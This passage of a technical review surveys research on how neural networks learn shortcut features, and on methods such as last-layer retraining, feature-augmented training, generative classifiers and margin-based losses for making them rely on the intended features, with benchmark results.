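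Some designers have reasons to accept less accurate predictions even without a distribution shift. An employer may not want a program that screens job applications to use gender, however well gender predicts past hiring decisions. But this justifies only the accuracy lost by giving up the information in gender. Removing gender can also damage the program's assessment of an applicant's skills, which a more careful procedure might avoid.

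Models can sometimes rely less on shortcuts without losing accuracy. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the object in about half the training batches and penalized the networks for sensitivity to those regions. When they added noise outside the object in the test images, accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 52.0% after ordinary training. On unaltered images, it was 75.0%, compared with 74.4%. The surroundings remained visible in the other batches, so the networks could still learn to use a flame to recognize a matchstick that was mostly out of sight.

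## Has a model that relies on shortcuts already learned the intended features?

If a network has already learned to recognise birds, it can be made to ignore the background without learning anything new. Only the weight that its final decision gives to the background has to change. In the grey-background test on Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained network recognised the birds well once the backgrounds were removed, which suggests that it had already learned the intended features. Last-layer retraining uses such features and changes only how the final layer weights them. Its results are the best evidence that suppressing the shortcut can be enough.

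### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a small balanced dataset from held-out examples, by keeping every example in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
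4. Run these examples through the frozen network and fit a new final layer to the representations that come out.

The fit is a logistic regression. If h(x) is the representation of image x and the labels y are +1 and −1, it finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

average of ln(1 + exp(−y(w·h(x) + b))) + α·Σ|wⱼ|

The last term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops features that contribute little. Its strength α is the only setting to tune. To use more of the held-out data, the researchers draw ten balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

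In the balanced data, the background matches the label only half the time, so using it doesn't help the new layer predict the label. The procedure is a form of suppression because only the labels indicate the bird. Because the earlier layers are frozen, any accuracy the network gains must come from features it already had.

The gains in worst-group accuracy were large:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
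|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. Last-layer retraining did about as well with group labels for only the validation set, but it lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

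They also tried the method on networks trained on ImageNet. To test reliance on backgrounds, they used a nine-class version of the dataset. A final layer fitted to the original pictures was 92% accurate on objects against black backgrounds but 86% accurate on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Refitting it on pictures with random backgrounds improved both scores. It also improved accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, which weren't used as backgrounds in the refitting data.

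The results for texture were less favourable. Image networks tend to identify objects by texture, where people would use shape. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow shape when it is shown pictures in which shape and texture conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Refitting its last layer on stylised pictures, which keep the shapes but replace the textures, raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%, so refitting the last layer achieved only about a fifth of that increase.

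That gap doesn't prove that the ordinary network had learned little about shape. Another network, trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, had a shape bias of only 20.5%, yet it did better than the ordinary network on artistic renditions and corrupted images. Shape bias measures which features a network uses, and that depends heavily on the last layer.

### Is the failure in the features or the readout?

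Waterbirds involves one known shortcut, so success there might not carry over to broader changes in the input. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested the same idea on benchmarks with the same classes across several domains, such as different visual styles. The network trains on pictures from some domains and then classifies pictures from another.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze its features, and fitted a linear classifier to them using labelled pictures from all the domains, including the test domain. They called this "cheating" because a real designer wouldn't have labelled pictures from the test domain, though the classifier was still tested on pictures it hadn't seen. For comparison, they trained a whole network with the same access to the test domain.

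The linear classifier beat the best existing method by about 10–15%, which it would not have done if ordinary training had failed to learn features that work in the test domain. It usually came close to the network trained with full access, though it fell about 5% short on a few domains. Features from pretraining alone did worse, so the network had learned something during fine-tuning that carried over to a domain it was not trained on.

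Most of the failure was therefore in the readout. But the experiment shows only that a good readout exists, and finding it took labels from the test domain. The experiment also doesn't show which features that readout used. Training on those labels could have led it to exploit cues peculiar to the test domain, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that features can suffice for accuracy without being meaningful.

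Their own method tries to find a good readout without the unfair access. It rescales each training domain's features to have the same average and the same spread in every direction, then fits one linear classifier to all of them. It also requires that a domain's average picture give no hint of the label. On frozen features, this method equalled or beat earlier ones. Several older methods that had given disappointing results on whole networks also did much better when applied only to the readout. Both results suggest that suppression works well on the last layer if the features are already there.

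### Why one layer can make such a difference

Researchers had noticed that last-layer retraining sometimes raised worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. If this effect were real, retraining could help remove shortcuts without counterexamples, which are examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated the cause in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

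The evidence did not support their initial hypothesis that long training makes each class's representations collapse around the majority group, and that retraining on fresh data undoes this by finding a wide-margin boundary. The representations had not collapsed even after three times the usual amount of training, and a group's margin predicted its accuracy poorly (on Waterbirds the correlations were below 0.3).

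The gains from retraining are better explained by the balance of the retraining data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. In the earlier studies, the balance had improved without anyone noticing. The standard Waterbirds validation set, for example, is more balanced than the training set. Another method gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 gets 37 times the weight of one at p = 0.95. Since the network's mistakes are mostly in minority groups, this weighting balances the groups without needing group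 labels.

One of their results supports the claim that the model doesn't need to learn anything new. A network retrained at a given ratio scored about the same on its worst group as one trained at that ratio from start to finish, and across ratios the two scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The features learned from badly unbalanced data were nearly as useful as those learned from balanced data.

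The same result implies that retraining can remove a shortcut only when it uses data in which the shortcut fails more often. Hill and colleagues also say that retraining works only if ordinary training has already learned both features. All their networks were extensively pretrained, so the study shows how to fix a readout when the features are present, but not how often they are present.

### Looking before the last layer

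A network can lose information from one layer to the next, so testing only the last layer may underestimate what it has learned. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer. They then used the best layer that comes before the one used in last-layer retraining, and discarded the layers after it.

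When they fitted the classifiers to the original training data, the worst-group scores were:

| Dataset | Last layer refitted | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These networks had useful features, but the final representation had partly lost them or made them harder to use. Uselis and Oh also measured how far new examples lay from training examples of the same group. For minority groups in the two celebrity datasets, this distance grew most in the final representation, which suggests that the late layers had specialised in the particular minority examples they were trained on.

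With plenty of balanced data for fitting the classifier, the advantage of earlier layers almost disappeared on Waterbirds, where the last two representations scored 94.0% and 93.9%. With at most 3% of those data, earlier layers were ahead by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. For vision transformers, a different type of network, the differences were small even in the tests that favoured earlier layers.

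Refitting the last layer on the original training data also helped somewhat in these experiments, which seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues' findings. A likely reason is that Uselis and Oh chose the layer and the settings using validation data from the shifted distribution. Their method therefore still needs some examples in which the shortcut fails.

Information can also be lost in the pooling step. A convolutional network applies many filters to a picture, and each filter produces a map of where it responded. The network then usually averages each map into a single number. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this step with Dominoes images, which place a handwritten digit next to a photograph. The photograph determines the label and the digit is the shortcut. Many filters responded to both, but at different places on the map. Averaging mixed the two responses,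 and the last layer couldn't separate them.

To measure reliance, they replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the total effect was as follows:

| Training | Photograph's share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 81.6% |
| Last layer and final convolutional layer refitted | 85.7% |
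| Averaging replaced by learned weights, last layer refitted | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training with digits unrelated to the label | 95.6% |

The learned weights let the network pick out the places that mattered on each map. With them, it relied on the photograph almost as much as a network that had never had a shortcut to use, even though its filters were unchanged from ordinary training. This may partly explain why Le and colleagues found that networks remained susceptible to shortcuts after last-layer retraining, which they tested on medical and other data.

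So both studies weaken the claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient, but they strengthen the claim that the intended features are already somewhere in the network, because neither study needed to train the frozen layers further.

### A shortcut that stops the feature from forming

All this evidence comes from networks that did learn the intended feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can prevent a network from learning it.

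Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

y = −x₁·x₂

The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, called the counterexamples. The other *d* − 3 numbers are random noise.

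The network has one hidden layer of *p* neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

Four neurons would be enough to compute XOR exactly, since (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/2 equals the label. All the weights start small, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them using a fresh batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked each neuron's shortcut weight, which is its weight on x₃, and its signal weight, which is the part of its weights in the direction useful for XOR. Training goes through three phases.

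In a very short first phase, called **alignment**, each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight aⱼ. Neurons that push the answer towards +1 then respond to x₃ = +1, and the others respond to x₃ = −1.

**Growth.** Each step then increases the shortcut weight by an amount proportional to

η(|shortcut weight| + θ)

where η is the learning rate and θ the initial size of the weights. This makes it grow exponentially. The signal weight can also grow in proportion to its size, but the constant part of its increase is smaller by a factor of about √d. The shortcut gets this head start because x₃ predicts the label by itself, while x₁ and x₂ do so only in combination. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is simply x₃ on nearly every input.

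The third phase, suppression, takes up most of the training. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the network's remaining error on it. The network now gets most examples right by a growing margin γ, so their effect shrinks like e^(−γ), and the growth of the signal weight slows with it. The counterexamples still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

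The theorem covers a training run that would be about long enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the counterexamples. The signal weights have barely grown from their random starting values, so retraining the last layer could recover little of the signal, and the network would still have to learn the intended features.

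The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink faster than 1/ln *d*, so that they become vanishingly rare. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut weight stops growing once the margin reaches

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is the shortcut's log-odds, the same quantity as its salience in Alavi's linear model. After that, the counterexamples can make themselves felt. In simulations with enough of them, some neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

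For a simplified version with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the signal weight takes to overtake the shortcut weight. If its starting value is s₀, the time is

ln(√γ* / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*)

With s₀ = 0.01, this takes 4.7 times as long when 1% of examples are counterexamples as when 10% are, and 32 times as long when 0.1% are. The formula is idealised, but it shows how the same network could seem either unable to learn a feature or merely slow to learn it, depending on when training stops.

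### Slower learning or no learning

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already studied this delay experimentally with a wider range of features. In one task, the label was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others. Such products get much harder to learn as they include more inputs, so Qiu, Kuang and Goel could set each feature's complexity precisely.

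Simpler shortcuts delayed the intended feature more, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply.

A short calculation explains part of the delay. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut, which is right 95% of the time, and is 95% confident in it. The remaining error is then 0.05 on the 95% of examples where the shortcut is right and 0.95 on the other 5%, an average of 0.095. Without a shortcut, the network would be guessing and its error would be 0.5 on every example, so the shortcut leaves the push towards the intended feature only 19% as strong. In general, the ratio is 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is right. It is 36% when λ is 90% and 4% when λ is 99%.

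With unlimited fresh data, the weaker training signal was still enough for the networks to eventually learn the intended feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. On datasets of limited size, slower learning reduced accuracy because the networks ran out of new examples before they had fully learned the feature.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the shortcut and the intended feature ended up in largely separate sets of neurons. The shortcut neurons persisted after the network had learned the task, and last-layer retraining worked by reducing their weights. Qiu and colleagues reported a similar separation in image networks, whereas Chew and Wang found that the two features shared the same filters. They may disagree because they used different measurements. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer for each feature and compared which neurons received large weights.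 Chew and Wang changed the image and recorded which filters responded. A filter could respond to both the digit and the photograph but be useful for identifying only one of them.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested whether removing irrelevant inputs after training works as well as restraining their influence during training. Their task had no shortcut, but thousands of inputs were irrelevant to the label. On the hardest examples, which depended on a combination of four factors, all 20 training procedures they tried scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When they froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs throughout training, three of these procedures scored between 68% and 71%. Blanking out the same inputs after full training left accuracy near chance. However, they didn't refit the readout of the fully trained network, and they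 caution that a different one might have recovered something.

### How much each layer forgets

The proofs and artificial tasks show that a shortcut can stop a network from learning the intended feature, but they don't show how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured this effect by building networks whose layers had learned from different data.

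They made two versions of each dataset. In the clean version, the shortcut had no connection with the label. In the skewed version, they replaced 127 of every 128 images with ones in which the shortcut matched the label. They then trained networks side by side, with some layers learning from clean data and the rest from skewed data, and tested them all on clean images. If err(A, B) is the error of a network whose earlier layers learned from data A and whose last layer learned from data B, they define

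forgetting = err(skewed, clean) − err(clean, clean)

encoding = err(skewed, skewed) − err(clean, skewed)

Extra error is the difference in error between the fully skewed and fully clean networks. Forgetting is the damage that remains in the earlier layers when the last layer has learned from clean data. Encoding is the error added when the earlier layers make the shortcut available to a last layer trained on skewed data. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

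| Dataset | Error, all clean | Error, all skewed | Extra error removed by a clean last layer | Extra error removed by clean earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a digit watermark | 4.3% | 25.3% | 76% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% | 100% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 80% | 94% |

A clean last layer removed 67% to 88% of the extra error across all three datasets and four types of network. This supports the argument for last-layer retraining, but not the stronger claim that the features are undamaged. On Waterbirds, a third of the extra error remained, about 5 percentage points. Most of the forgetting happened in the layers just before the last, which fits Uselis and Oh's finding that earlier layers can be more useful.

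More surprisingly, the final column shows that training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds when the earlier layers had learned from clean data. The shortcut matched the label in nearly every skewed image, but with good enough features available, the last layer used the intended ones even without balanced data. This is a reason to improve the representation, and some training schemes aim to enrich it for this purpose, even where the last layer could be repaired.

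### What decides whether the features are there

Pretraining explains many of the best results. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured the quality of a network's features by worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The choice of architecture and pretraining strongly affected this accuracy, while fine-tuning on the task itself often added little. The paper warns against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining, because a network may have learned about birds before being trained on the dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks did require fine-tuning, so pretraining removes the need to learn a feature only if it has already covered that feature. Retraining only the last layer almost sufficed for Alavi's pretrained networks on birds but failed for those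 trained from scratch on cats and dogs.

**The relative complexity of the features** matters more without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of Dominoes image. The shortcut was always a simple digit (zero or one), and the intended feature was a harder digit, an item of clothing, or a vehicle (car or truck). When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three. A new last layer fitted to balanced data still recovered the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles.

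Some rules are too complex for a network to learn even when no shortcut is available, so removing a shortcut can't help it learn them. Zhang and Liu trained a small network on products of up to 20 noisy inputs. It did well on products of up to eight and scored between 75% and 85% on products of ten, depending on the training procedure. On products of thirteen or more it was close to chance, although an ideal classifier would still have scored above 90%.

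**The strength of the correlation** affects both how attractive the shortcut is and how much error remains to drive further learning. On the Dominoes images, lowering it from 100% to 99% was enough for the networks to learn all three intended features almost as well as if there had been no shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines correlation with feature strength in a condition for the shortcut to be learned faster at the start of training:

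βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and α describes how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If they agree 95% of the time, the shortcut has the early advantage unless the intended feature is at least 90% as strong. In practice, a shortcut's strength and its agreement with the label are not fully independent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), shortcuts that were more strongly correlated with the label were also more available to the network.

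The number of counterexamples depends on the size of the dataset as well as their share of it. One per cent of a thousand images is ten, which a network can memorise, while one per cent of a million is ten thousand. This is why the networks of Qiu and colleagues could overcome a 99% correlation with unlimited data but did worse with limited data. A pretrained network may learn the intended feature without any counterexamples, as on the version of Waterbirds with no mismatched backgrounds, but last-layer retraining still needs some to determine which features the readout should use.

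A designer with enough balanced data can check which situation applies by fitting a readout to the frozen network, training a whole network on the same data, and comparing the two. A large gap, like the one for Alavi's cats and dogs, means that the frozen features are inadequate. A small gap would suggest that changing the readout is enough. But the comparison covers only the shortcuts that the designer has balanced. If another shortcut still predicts the label in those data, both networks can use it, and the gap will be small even if neither has learned the intended feature.

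## How can training make a model learn features it would otherwise neglect?

Shortcuts can leave the intended feature too weak for last-layer retraining to use, as with Alavi's cats and dogs. Several training methods are meant to prevent this by making the network learn a wider range of features. The designer doesn't have to specify the intended features in advance, but something must still determine which features the final decision uses.

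### Training on the network's mistakes

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, began by asking why a common kind of suppression, the invariance penalty, often fails. These penalties use training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. A widely used one, IRMv1, adds this term to the ordinary loss:

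λ · Σₑ (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²

Here f is the network's output, Lₑ is its loss in environment *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is large if scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment.

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours, shows why this penalty works against shortcuts. The digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour does so 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only shape minimises its loss in both environments with an output of size ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so its penalty can be zero. A classifier that uses only colour would need an output of size 2.20 in the first environment and 1.39 in the second. Because no single size minimises the loss in both, it always incurs a penalty.

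But a network whose output is always zero incurs no penalty either. Chen and colleagues proved that a small network trained with a strong penalty from the start learns neither feature. With ordinary training, the network learns both at once, and learns the shortcut faster if the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. If the penalty is added after enough ordinary training, the first step with the penalty strengthens the intended feature and weakens the shortcut. If it is added while the intended feature is still weak, that step weakens the intended feature further. These last two results cover only a single step, but in experiments the success of several penalties also depended heavily on how long ordinary training had run beforehand.

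Their remedy, feature-augmented training (FeAT), works in rounds:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Separate the training examples that it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Attach a new final layer and train again, with extra weight on the mistakes, while keeping the old final layer accurate on the examples it got right.
4. Repeat until a new final layer can no longer reach a set training accuracy, then average the final layers.

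The loss in round *k* is

maxᵢ L(Aᵢ; wₖ) + λ Σᵢ L(Rᵢ; wᵢ)

The sets Aᵢ are the full training set and the examples the model got wrong in each earlier round. The sets Rᵢ are the examples it got right in each earlier round, and wᵢ is the final layer from round *i*. The experiments used a lighter version that keeps only the latest sets.

| Round on ColoredMNIST | Training accuracy | Accuracy on shifted test data | Accuracy on examples to be retained |
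|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 11.1% | |
| 2 | 71.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 10.1% | 43.8% |

Colour alone predicts the correct label for 85% of the training images, so the network evidently learned colour in the first round. In the second round it learned shape, which was useful for the images with misleading colours. In a third round it learned colour again and lost much of what it had learned before, so the stopping point matters. For the lighter version, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing that point by checking accuracy on retained examples or on validation data from a shifted distribution.

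Learning shape did not ensure that a classifier would use it. A classifier fitted to frozen FeAT features without a penalty scored 17.3% on the shifted test data. Adding the IRMv1 penalty raised the score to 70.6%, close to the 75% achievable using shape. With the same penalty, a classifier fitted to frozen features from ordinary training scored only 59.8%.

The gains on more realistic data were uneven. FeAT without a penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.5% to 68.1%, and raised accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images tested on a new hospital, from 74.3% to 77.8%. On four other datasets the change was less than two points. To measure the features, the researchers refitted the last layer on data from outside the training distribution. On CivilComments this gave 77.3% with features from either ordinary training or FeAT, and on the other four datasets they tested,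 FeAT's features did better by 0.1 to 1.6 points. So on CivilComments, FeAT improved how the network used its features, but there is little sign that ordinary training had missed any.

### Modelling the whole input

A standard classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier estimates how probable the input would be under each label, p(x | y), and chooses the label with the highest value of

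p(x | y) · p(y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images of a given class. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the network predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error over several noise samples. For text, they trained a language model with a label marker at the start of each text, then chose the label under which the model gave the text the highest probability.

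Once a standard classifier can label most Waterbirds pictures by their backgrounds, those pictures provide little further training signal. A generative classifier still has to predict what the bird looks like, so it benefits from learning how a gull differs from a sparrow. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation. On comments where the shortcut worked, the training signal, measured by gradient size, soon vanished for the standard classifier but grew slightly for the generative one.

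A generative classifier that has learned both features needn't use them equally. Suppose the intended feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the shortcut has size B and the right sign with probability ρ. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative classifier, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Given unlimited data, the intended feature typically contributes 2/σ² to its score, and the shortcut contributes

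(2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Because B cancels out, amplifying the shortcut doesn't increase its influence, although it would in a widest-margin classifier. With ρ = 0.9, the shortcut contributes 4.4. If σ is 0.15, the intended feature contributes 88.9, so the shortcut hardly matters. If σ is 0.6, the intended feature contributes only 5.6, and accuracy on examples with a misleading shortcut is about 63%, compared with 95% using the intended feature alone.

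Simulations by Li and colleagues with limited data and many noise features are consistent with this. At σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. A generative classifier thus favours whichever feature varies least within a class, so it helps only when that is the intended feature.

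Reducing reliance on shortcuts was apparently enough, or nearly enough, for robustness on five benchmarks. All the networks in this comparison started from random weights and were tuned without group labels.

| Dataset | Standard, familiar data | Standard, shifted data | Generative, familiar data | Generative, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
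| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The table's shifted-data results are accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others. The generative classifier also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts, though sampling equally from each class did almost as well on CelebA (68.9%).

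In the image comparison, the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard network had 26 million, but larger standard networks did no better. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because the diffusion model has to run many times to classify one picture. Li and colleagues call this amount impractical at present.

### The case against generative text classifiers

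Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon. They used BERT as the standard classifier and GPT-2, an early language model, as the generative one. They also tested a hybrid that learns to predict the whole text and then its label, so classifying takes a single prediction.

Li and colleagues had tried a similar hybrid on the same dataset, CivilComments, and the two sets of results conflict. Kasa and colleagues' figures are for the largest models they trained from scratch.

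| Classifier | Li: average | Li: worst group | Kasa: average | Kasa: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4% | 35.7% | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Hybrid (label after the text) | 91.7% | 35.4% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Generative (label before the text) | 79.8% | 61.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how readily each classifier labels a comment toxic. Nearly nine in ten comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more comments loses average accuracy but catches more of the toxic comments in rare groups. Li and colleagues' generative model has the lowest average in the table and the highest worst-group score, as expected if it flags more comments. Neither study compares the classifiers when they flag the same share of comments.

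Kasa and colleagues also report that their smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group. Its other scores (88.6% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.833) are exactly what a classifier would get by labeling every comment harmless when 88.6% of them are. The model failed to learn anything, so its result is little evidence about shortcuts.

Their better evidence comes from small artificial datasets, where they could compare networks of similar size. The data resembled the Gaussian example above, with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The standard network had 17,410 parameters, and the generative one, which predicted each input feature from the label and the features before it, had 18,440. The standard network did better on its worst group throughout, and the generative one fell to near chance as the researchers added irrelevant features. The standard model also did better when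 they compared two small transformers, one of each kind.

Li and colleagues found that irrelevant noise favours the generative approach. Kasa and colleagues attribute the difference to discriminant analysis, which calculates its solution directly and assumes nearly the right shape for the data. A network has to learn that shape by gradient descent, and errors in modelling irrelevant features can outweigh the evidence from the intended one. The number of examples also differed. Li and colleagues mapped when each approach does better using only 32 examples, with about a thousand features.

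A further test used film reviews rewritten so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. With a 90% correlation between style and sentiment, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero and BERT's was about 27%. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as in how they classify, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the gap. The two papers give stronger support for generative classifiers on images than on text, but no general guarantee for either.

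### Equal margins

Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier memorised its exceptions despite having a perfect feature available, hold that changing the loss function can be enough. The ordinary loss on an example is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

where *m* is the margin, meaning the network's output multiplied by the label. A larger margin always lowers this loss. The network can therefore keep gaining from examples on which the shortcut adds to the evidence.

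A classifier that uses only a perfect intended feature can give every example the same margin. Suppose the intended feature contributes *a* to the margin and the shortcut contributes *c*. The margin is then *a* + *c* where the shortcut is right and *a* − *c* where it is wrong, so the margins are equal only if *c* is zero. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear task, with more training examples than features, any classifier with equal margins relies on the intended feature alone.

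They tested four losses that discourage large margins. The simplest, which earlier researchers had named spectral decoupling, is

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²

With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18 and rises on either side, so strengthening a shortcut no longer lowers the loss on examples that are already well classified.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when no group labels were available, even for tuning. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified.

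| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| JTT | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, but all four losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets. Training with them also took no longer than ordinary training, whereas JTT took two to six times as long. But 78.7% on Waterbirds is well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by refitting the last layer on balanced data.

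The theory also does not cover large networks. A network with more parameters than examples can equalise its margins in many ways, for instance by relying on the shortcut and using memorised details to make up the difference on examples where the shortcut fails. And it assumes that the intended feature determines the label. If the bird predicts the correct label for only 90% of examples, a classifier based on the bird alone has a negative margin on the other 10%, so equal margins no longer identify that classifier.

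### Larger training steps

Results with the ordinary loss can differ considerably depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that raising the rate tenfold improved ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by 20 points. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They used artificial tasks, altered digit and object pictures, CelebA and Waterbirds, with networks ranging from small fully connected ones to a pretrained transformer. Higher rates generally made the networks more accurate where the shortcut failed, up to the point where training became unstable. Changing other settings, such as the batch size or the penalty on weights, worked no better overall.

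Their explanation starts when a network has learned the shortcut but little else. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the counterexamples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose 5% of the examples are counterexamples and the network follows the shortcut on all of them. If its outputs have size 1, the counterexamples account for 18% of the total loss. At size 2 they account for 47%, and at size 6 for 99%. Training then focuses almost entirely on the counterexamples, much as if the designer had found them and given them extra weight. With small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the counterexamples.

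In line with this, networks were also more accurate on balanced test data when counterexamples had at some point dominated the loss more strongly. This is a correlation, and Puli and colleagues had offered nearly the opposite explanation, that large steps help by keeping margins from growing too large. Both explanations could be true at different stages of training, but neither paper tests one against the other.

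Raising the learning rate takes no extra work, so it is worth trying before more complex methods. It can't help if the shortcut matches the label in every training example, because there are then no counterexamples to dominate the loss.

### Training predictors to disagree

When the shortcut is always right in the training data, a method needs information from elsewhere. Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. A classifier could fit the labels perfectly using either the animal or the background. Unlabelled photographs that include cows on sand would show that the two rules can give different answers, but not which rule is right.

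Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such photographs to train one network with two final layers, called heads. Their method, DivDis, trains both heads to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on the unlabelled data statistically independent. It does so by minimising their mutual information,

Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures to which the heads give labels *a* and *b*. If two equally common labels always coincide, this is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the heads always disagree, since one is then just the reverse of the other and may use the same feature. It is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. A further term keeps each head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

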